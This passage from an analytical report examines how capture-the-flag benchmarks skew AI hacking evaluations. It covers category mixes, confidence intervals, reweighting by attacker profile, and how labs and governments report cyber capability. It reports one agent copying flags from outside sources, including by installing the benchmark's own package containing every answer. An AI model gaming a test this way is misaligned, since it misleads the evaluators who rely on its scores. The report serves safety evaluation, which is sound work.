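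Nineteen models are nearly enough for the ideal test, and combining these results with category scores for the same models would be an easy way to start. The outcome would apply only to breaking into a single machine. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, cautions that tests on single machines can't support conclusions about moving through a network.

### Evidence from human players

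Studies that compare human players' category scores with their later performance at work are hard to find, even though people have played CTFs for decades and many players work in security. Employers recruit at contests, which shows that they value the skill but not that it predicts performance at work. Švábenský and colleagues' analysis of contest solutions covers what players practise but not how well they do afterwards.

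A useful study would test people before they were hired, have someone who didn't know their scores rate their work, and control for experience and general reasoning ability. Such a study would be harder to run now because players use AI. Macaulay and colleagues observed that models could solve nearly all of the binary exploitation challenges at DiceCTF, and under those conditions a team's score no longer measures its members' ability.

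Even a clear result for people might not carry over to models. Human players specialise because practice takes time, so someone who excels at web challenges may know little cryptography. A model can learn about every category in the same training, and its weaknesses, such as getting stuck in a text editor, are often unlike a person's.

### Does general ability explain the rankings?

The main argument against worrying about the category mix is that better models are better at everything. If so, any reasonable set of challenges would rank models in the same order, whether cryptography made up 10 per cent of it or 40.

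Studies of general benchmarks give this view considerable support. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier analyses in which pairs of benchmarks had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

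Hacking ability also seems to grow along with programming ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from the research organisation METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. But two skills that both improve with every new release will appear closely linked over time, even if one doesn't predict the other among models released in the same month.

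Benchmarks can also rank models differently even when they share a strong general factor. If one factor explains 75 per cent of the variation in every benchmark, two benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.75. Assuming normally distributed scores, two models picked at random would then swap places between the benchmarks about 23 per cent of the time. Swaps would be more common between models of similar strength, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

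A single factor does not always explain benchmark scores well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation, and the researchers needed three to describe the scores adequately. Safety benchmarks partly measure how readily a model refuses a request, which may have little to do with ability, but refusals also affect hacking tests, as Opus 4.7's did in AgentCyberRange. No comparable analysis of CTF categories appears to exist.

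The argument from general ability is probably right about models that are far apart in ability. A model that does well on Cybench will almost certainly beat one from two years earlier at real attacks, whatever the benchmark's mix of tasks. The argument is much less convincing for models of similar ability, because the choice of tasks, cheating and chance can each change their ranking.

It also concerns only rankings, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do. Tech Times cites CAIBench, a collection of security tests on which models scored about 70 per cent for knowledge but 20 to 40 per cent in multi-step attack and defence. Even if the models had ranked the same on both, the 70 per cent would have been a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

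## Reporting by category and choosing a better-balanced set of tasks

Nobody seems to have shown which category best predicts success in a real attack, so an auditor can't keep only the predictive categories and drop the rest. The table compares five ways auditors and benchmark builders can handle a skewed mix of categories.

| Remedy | Extra cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish category scores with counts and intervals | Almost none | Small categories stay uninformative, and people may still quote only the total |
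| Reweight to a stated attacker profile | Almost none | The weights are judgements, and a handful of tasks can decide the result |
| Drop weakly related categories | None | Few tasks remain, and rare but serious skills go untested |
| Add tasks to small categories | Hours of skilled work per task | The new tasks are still isolated puzzles |
| Move to ranges and real software | Highest | Results depend heavily on the agent program, and the new tests have a skew of their own |

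### Publishing and reweighting category scores

Category scores take little extra work because every test already records which tasks the model solved. The standard output often omits this detail. For example, AISI's port of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark scores a model by "a simple proportion" of the challenges. Anyone who runs it can sort the results by category in a few minutes. They should also list the tasks they ran and give the counts behind each percentage.

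Reweighting uses the same results, and the precision it loses is easy to estimate. A rough 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) either side of the reweighted score, where

SE = √(Σ v_c² s_c (1 − s_c) / n_c)

Here v_c is a category's weight, s_c is the model's score in it as a fraction, and n_c is its number of tasks. The weight is squared, so a category with a large weight and few tasks causes most of the uncertainty. The formula fails when a model solves all or none of a category's tasks, because it then gives that score zero uncertainty.

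A developer who sets the weights after seeing the results can choose the attacker profile that makes the model look safest. Publishing the weights before the test prevents this.

### Dropping tasks and adding new ones

Dropping cryptography, reversing and forensics would shrink Cybench from 40 tasks to 14. A model that solved all 14 could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 77 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if it solved all 40. InterCode-CTF would keep 39 tasks, but 33 of them are general skills tasks that are trivial for current models.

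Giving a category zero weight has the same effect on the score as dropping its tasks, but keeps its results visible. That is usually the better choice, especially for cryptography, now that AI models have found weaknesses in systems people use. Dropping tasks makes sense mainly when running them costs too much.

Adding tasks to a small category makes its score more precise, but slowly. As a rule of thumb, a category needs about 24 tasks for a confidence interval of 20 percentage points either side of the score, and about 96 for 10 points. Cybench would need 22 more binary exploitation tasks to reach 24. Yan reports that each task in CVE-Bench, a set of 40 publicly catalogued flaws in web applications, took 5 to 24 hours of work to build. At that rate, 22 tasks would take 110 to 528 hours.

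Live contests are an easier source of new tasks. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online contests between January and August 2025. CTFusion enters several agents through one team account and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so it barely affects the human competition. But the organisers choose the mix of categories. Each contest also happens only once, so Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

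Even a balanced benchmark, with 100 tasks in every category, couldn't test movement through a network or the ability to avoid detection, because each task would end when the model finds the flag.

### Moving to ranges and real software

Ranges and real software can test some of this missing work, but they cost more. According to Yan, the first evaluation on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, used more than $40,000 of model access and 1,000 hours on specialised processors. Costs also vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5 solved 22 of BB Arena's 100 websites and web services and cost $923 to run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 for $33.

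Range results also depend on the program that connects the model to the network. Yan describes MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical data in three of the networks with the best earlier agent program, and in 37 with a program called Incalmo. Incalmo lets the model choose broad actions, such as scanning or moving to another machine, and leaves the exact commands to specialised agents. A developer who tested Sonnet 4 only with the earlier program would have badly underestimated it.

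Tests on real software can be hard to interpret for another reason. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a suite of off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. This is much more realistic than a CTF, but if a model finds nothing, the tester may not know whether the model missed a flaw or there was none within reach.

### What Anthropic reports

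In April 2026 Anthropic still published Cybench results, with one overall figure for each model. By September it had dropped CTF benchmarks from its main tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has four capability tests, all on real software:

- ExploitBench asks the model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs.
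- OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source programs and asks it to find and exploit flaws without hints. It got the top grade on 17.
- Firefox 147 supplies crashes in an old version of that browser and asks for working exploits. The model produced one in 245 of 250 attempts.
- ExploitGym asks it to turn known flaws into working exploits.

These tests are much more realistic, but they are also skewed. They all involve compiled programs, so a contest organiser would class almost all of them as binary exploitation. Anthropic has gone from a benchmark that was 40 per cent cryptography to a suite with no web attacks and no work inside a network. The new suite covers only part of the flaw research profile, and even less of the espionage and extortion profiles.

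Benchmarks built on real software can also become saturated, and their task lists can change. Mythos 5.1 already scores 98 per cent on the Firefox test, and Anthropic has retired CyberGym because models had saturated it. ExploitGym originally included 898 software flaws, but Anthropic's version has 869.

Anthropic's risk rating covers more than any of the four tests measures. A model in its lower tier, Tier 1, gives meaningful help with known attack methods but needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations on its own, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though it said the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Exploit scores are useful evidence for the rating but aren't enough to decide it, because none of the four tests requires the model to carry out a whole operation.

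### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI has used a single CTF percentage to describe progress. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports a rise from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company cited this rise when it announced that it would plan as though every new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its Preparedness Framework for handling dangerous capabilities.

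OpenAI's formal ratings use other evidence. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates that family of models High rather than Critical, the top level. The two strongest models could find flaws and build pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves. OpenAI (2026) later classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Before the release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

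OpenAI also hires outside testers such as Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups its short challenges by what an attacker does. This is more useful than grouping them by contest category.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

A simple average of the three rows would rise from 77 to 84 per cent without showing that evasion had hardly changed. Irregular also found that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, so OpenAI's Critical rating must rest on more than Irregular's results.

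OpenAI still tests contest skills such as reversing. *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the Italian technology site noze, lists SRE-Bench, a test of reversing compiled programs, alongside ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Astra solved 88 per cent of the SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt. Reporting reversing separately from exploitation lets readers decide how much weight to give it.

### Google DeepMind's framework

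Google DeepMind tried to get the mix right before choosing any tasks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with Mandiant's records and other incident data. They chose seven representative attacks:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which knocks a service offline
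- intercepting communications
- SQL injection
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a website for other visitors' browsers to run
- attacks on unknown flaws.

The researchers divided each attack into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. They used incident data and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They then picked 50 private CTF challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) to test the skills those stages require.

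The argument for this method is that AI makes the biggest difference where it greatly reduces the effort a laborious step takes. You can't identify those steps from incident counts alone.

The team gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old model, up to 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11 of the 50. The paper reports only percentages for each skill, but if each challenge falls under only one skill, the counts below are the only ones that fit the published figures.

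| Skill | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Malware development | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 1 of 16 | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also argued that existing tests give too much weight to exploitation and too little to evasion, reconnaissance and keeping access. The table supports them, although the groups are small. A gap as large as the one between operational security and exploitation would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

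The framework makes the choice of tasks much easier to defend, but the CTF format still has limits. Phishing is one of the seven attacks, yet none of the three types of challenge the team describes involves deceiving a person. The researchers also wanted to measure how much AI reduces an attacker's costs, which the share of challenges solved measures only indirectly.

### CAIBench's mixed design

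Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of test in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* instead of rebalancing one. CAIBench includes jeopardy challenges, attack-defence contests, cyber ranges, multiple-choice questions and a privacy test in which models must find personal data in text. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells one of the models they tested.

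CAIBench shows that variety alone doesn't produce balance. It has 117 jeopardy challenges (27 of them about hacking robots), 14 range challenges and 10 attack-defence contests, while the question sets it draws on contain more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. If every item counted equally, practical hacking would make up about 1 per cent of the score. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues sensibly report the parts separately.

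Separate reporting also shows differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46 per cent of the Cybench tasks and GPT-5 solved 28 per cent, but GPT-5 did better on the ranges, at 60 per cent compared with 50. There are only ten ranges, so GPT-5 led by just one, which is weak evidence that puzzles and ranges measure different things.

The labels also need checking. One "range", Leet Messenger, involves analysing network traffic, decoding Base64 and reversing a program, which sounds like a forensics or reversing challenge. Another mostly involves getting a command past a website's input handling. An auditor who relied on the label would overestimate how much of CAIBench tests movement through a network.

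### How governments group their tasks

AISI sorts its short tasks into vulnerability research, reversing, web exploitation and cryptography. These groups suit research into unknown flaws better than the usual six categories because none of them is for hidden-image puzzles or miscellaneous tasks. But the grouping helps readers little when AISI publishes only a combined result, as it did for open-weight models.

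CAISI's judgement of GLM-5.2 was even broader. Comparing overall capabilities helps show how far one developer is behind another, but not which kinds of attack a model could help with.

US government tests may become harder for outsiders to audit. Constantin reported in July 2026 that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Secrecy helps by preventing developers from training on the tasks. But the agencies could publish the number of tasks in each category, which would reveal very little about the tasks themselves.

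### The case for keeping a skewed benchmark

Old CTF benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. After installing the software, a researcher can start AISI's port of Cybench with a single command and compare the result with scores going back to 2024. Replacing the tasks every year would prevent that comparison.

A skewed benchmark can also rank models correctly. Lee and colleagues' three models ranked in the same order on NYU CTF Bench as in live contests. Three models are too few to prove much, but the result fits the view that general ability explains large differences between models.

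Comparisons over time only work if the test conditions stay the same. When Lee and colleagues gave the D-CIPHER agent a web search tool, its average score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. The logs contained 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains all the flags. Anyone comparing scores from different years therefore needs to know whether the agents had internet access.

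The strongest argument for keeping old benchmarks is that a low score might rule out dangerous ability, but this holds only if an attack requires the skill being tested. Most intrusions don't require cryptography skills, so a low cryptography score rules out very little. Even a low exploitation score isn't reassuring by itself, because a model may be much better at other skills, as Gemini 2.0 Flash was at operational security.

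A low score in every category is better evidence that a model can't run an intrusion alone. Nearly all the tasks require a model to run commands, read the output and correct its mistakes, and so does an intrusion. A model that can't do this even on easy tasks would probably fail at an intrusion too. It could still help a person write phishing messages, which no CTF category covers.

The model also needs a fair chance to succeed. BB Arena excludes 11 of its 31 tested configurations from its ranking because safety refusals stopped them on more than ten of the 100 targets. Someone who removes those safeguards might get a very different result. A weak agent program or a small budget can also lower scores, as Sonnet 4's jump from three networks to 37 shows.

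Finally, each category needs enough tasks. A model that fails both of Cybench's binary exploitation tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 84 per cent on similar ones. If it failed all 39 of the binary exploitation tasks in NYU CTF Bench, the upper limit would be 9 per cent.

Under these conditions, old benchmarks are useful only as a first check. A high score is a reason to run more realistic tests, and very low scores in every category suggest that a model is far from running an attack on its own. A middling score with weak cryptography results is no reason to assume that a model poses little risk.

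### A specimen report

The specimen below uses Lee and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the EnIGMA agent. The numbers only illustrate the format.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | NYU CTF Bench, 180 challenges from 2017 to 2023 |
| Model and agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash with EnIGMA |
| Attempts | Up to three per challenge, at about $3 each; one success counts as a solve |
| Known problem | Solutions are public, so the model may have seen some in training |
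| Work not tested | Deceiving people, using stolen accounts, moving between machines, keeping access, avoiding detection, choosing targets |

The category table gives exact 95 per cent intervals.

| Category | Tasks | Share of tasks | Solved | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 50 | 28% | 6 | 12% | 5–24% |
| Reverse engineering | 47 | 26% | 9 | 19% | 9–33% |
| Forensics | 14 | 8% | 1 | 7% | 0–34% |
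| Web | 15 | 8% | 3 | 20% | 4–48% |
| Binary exploitation | 34 | 19% | 6 | 18% | 7–35% |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 11% | 6 | 30% | 12–54% |
| All | 180 | 100% | 31 | 17% | 12–24% |

The next table applies two of the attacker profiles, with intervals from the rough formula given earlier. The last column shows the full score if the model failed all the untested work and if it succeeded at all of it, treating the category scores as exact.

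| Profile | Score on tested work | Rough interval | Weight of untested work | Possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research into unknown flaws | 18.5% | 10–27% | 10 of 100 points | 17–27% |
| State espionage | 13.2% | 6–20% | 40 of 100 points | 8–48% |

The flaw research score is close to the headline score but less certain. Although it uses 146 tasks, it is only about as precise as an unweighted score on 79 tasks, because 15 web tasks make up a third of its weight. The espionage score is lower mainly because forensics makes up 42 per cent of its tested weight and the model solved only one forensics task. Solving one more forensics task would have raised the score by three points.

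The specimen leaves out mass extortion because the benchmark tests only 20 of that profile's 100 points. The model's score on the full profile could be anywhere from 3 to 83 per cent, a range too wide to support any decision about the model.
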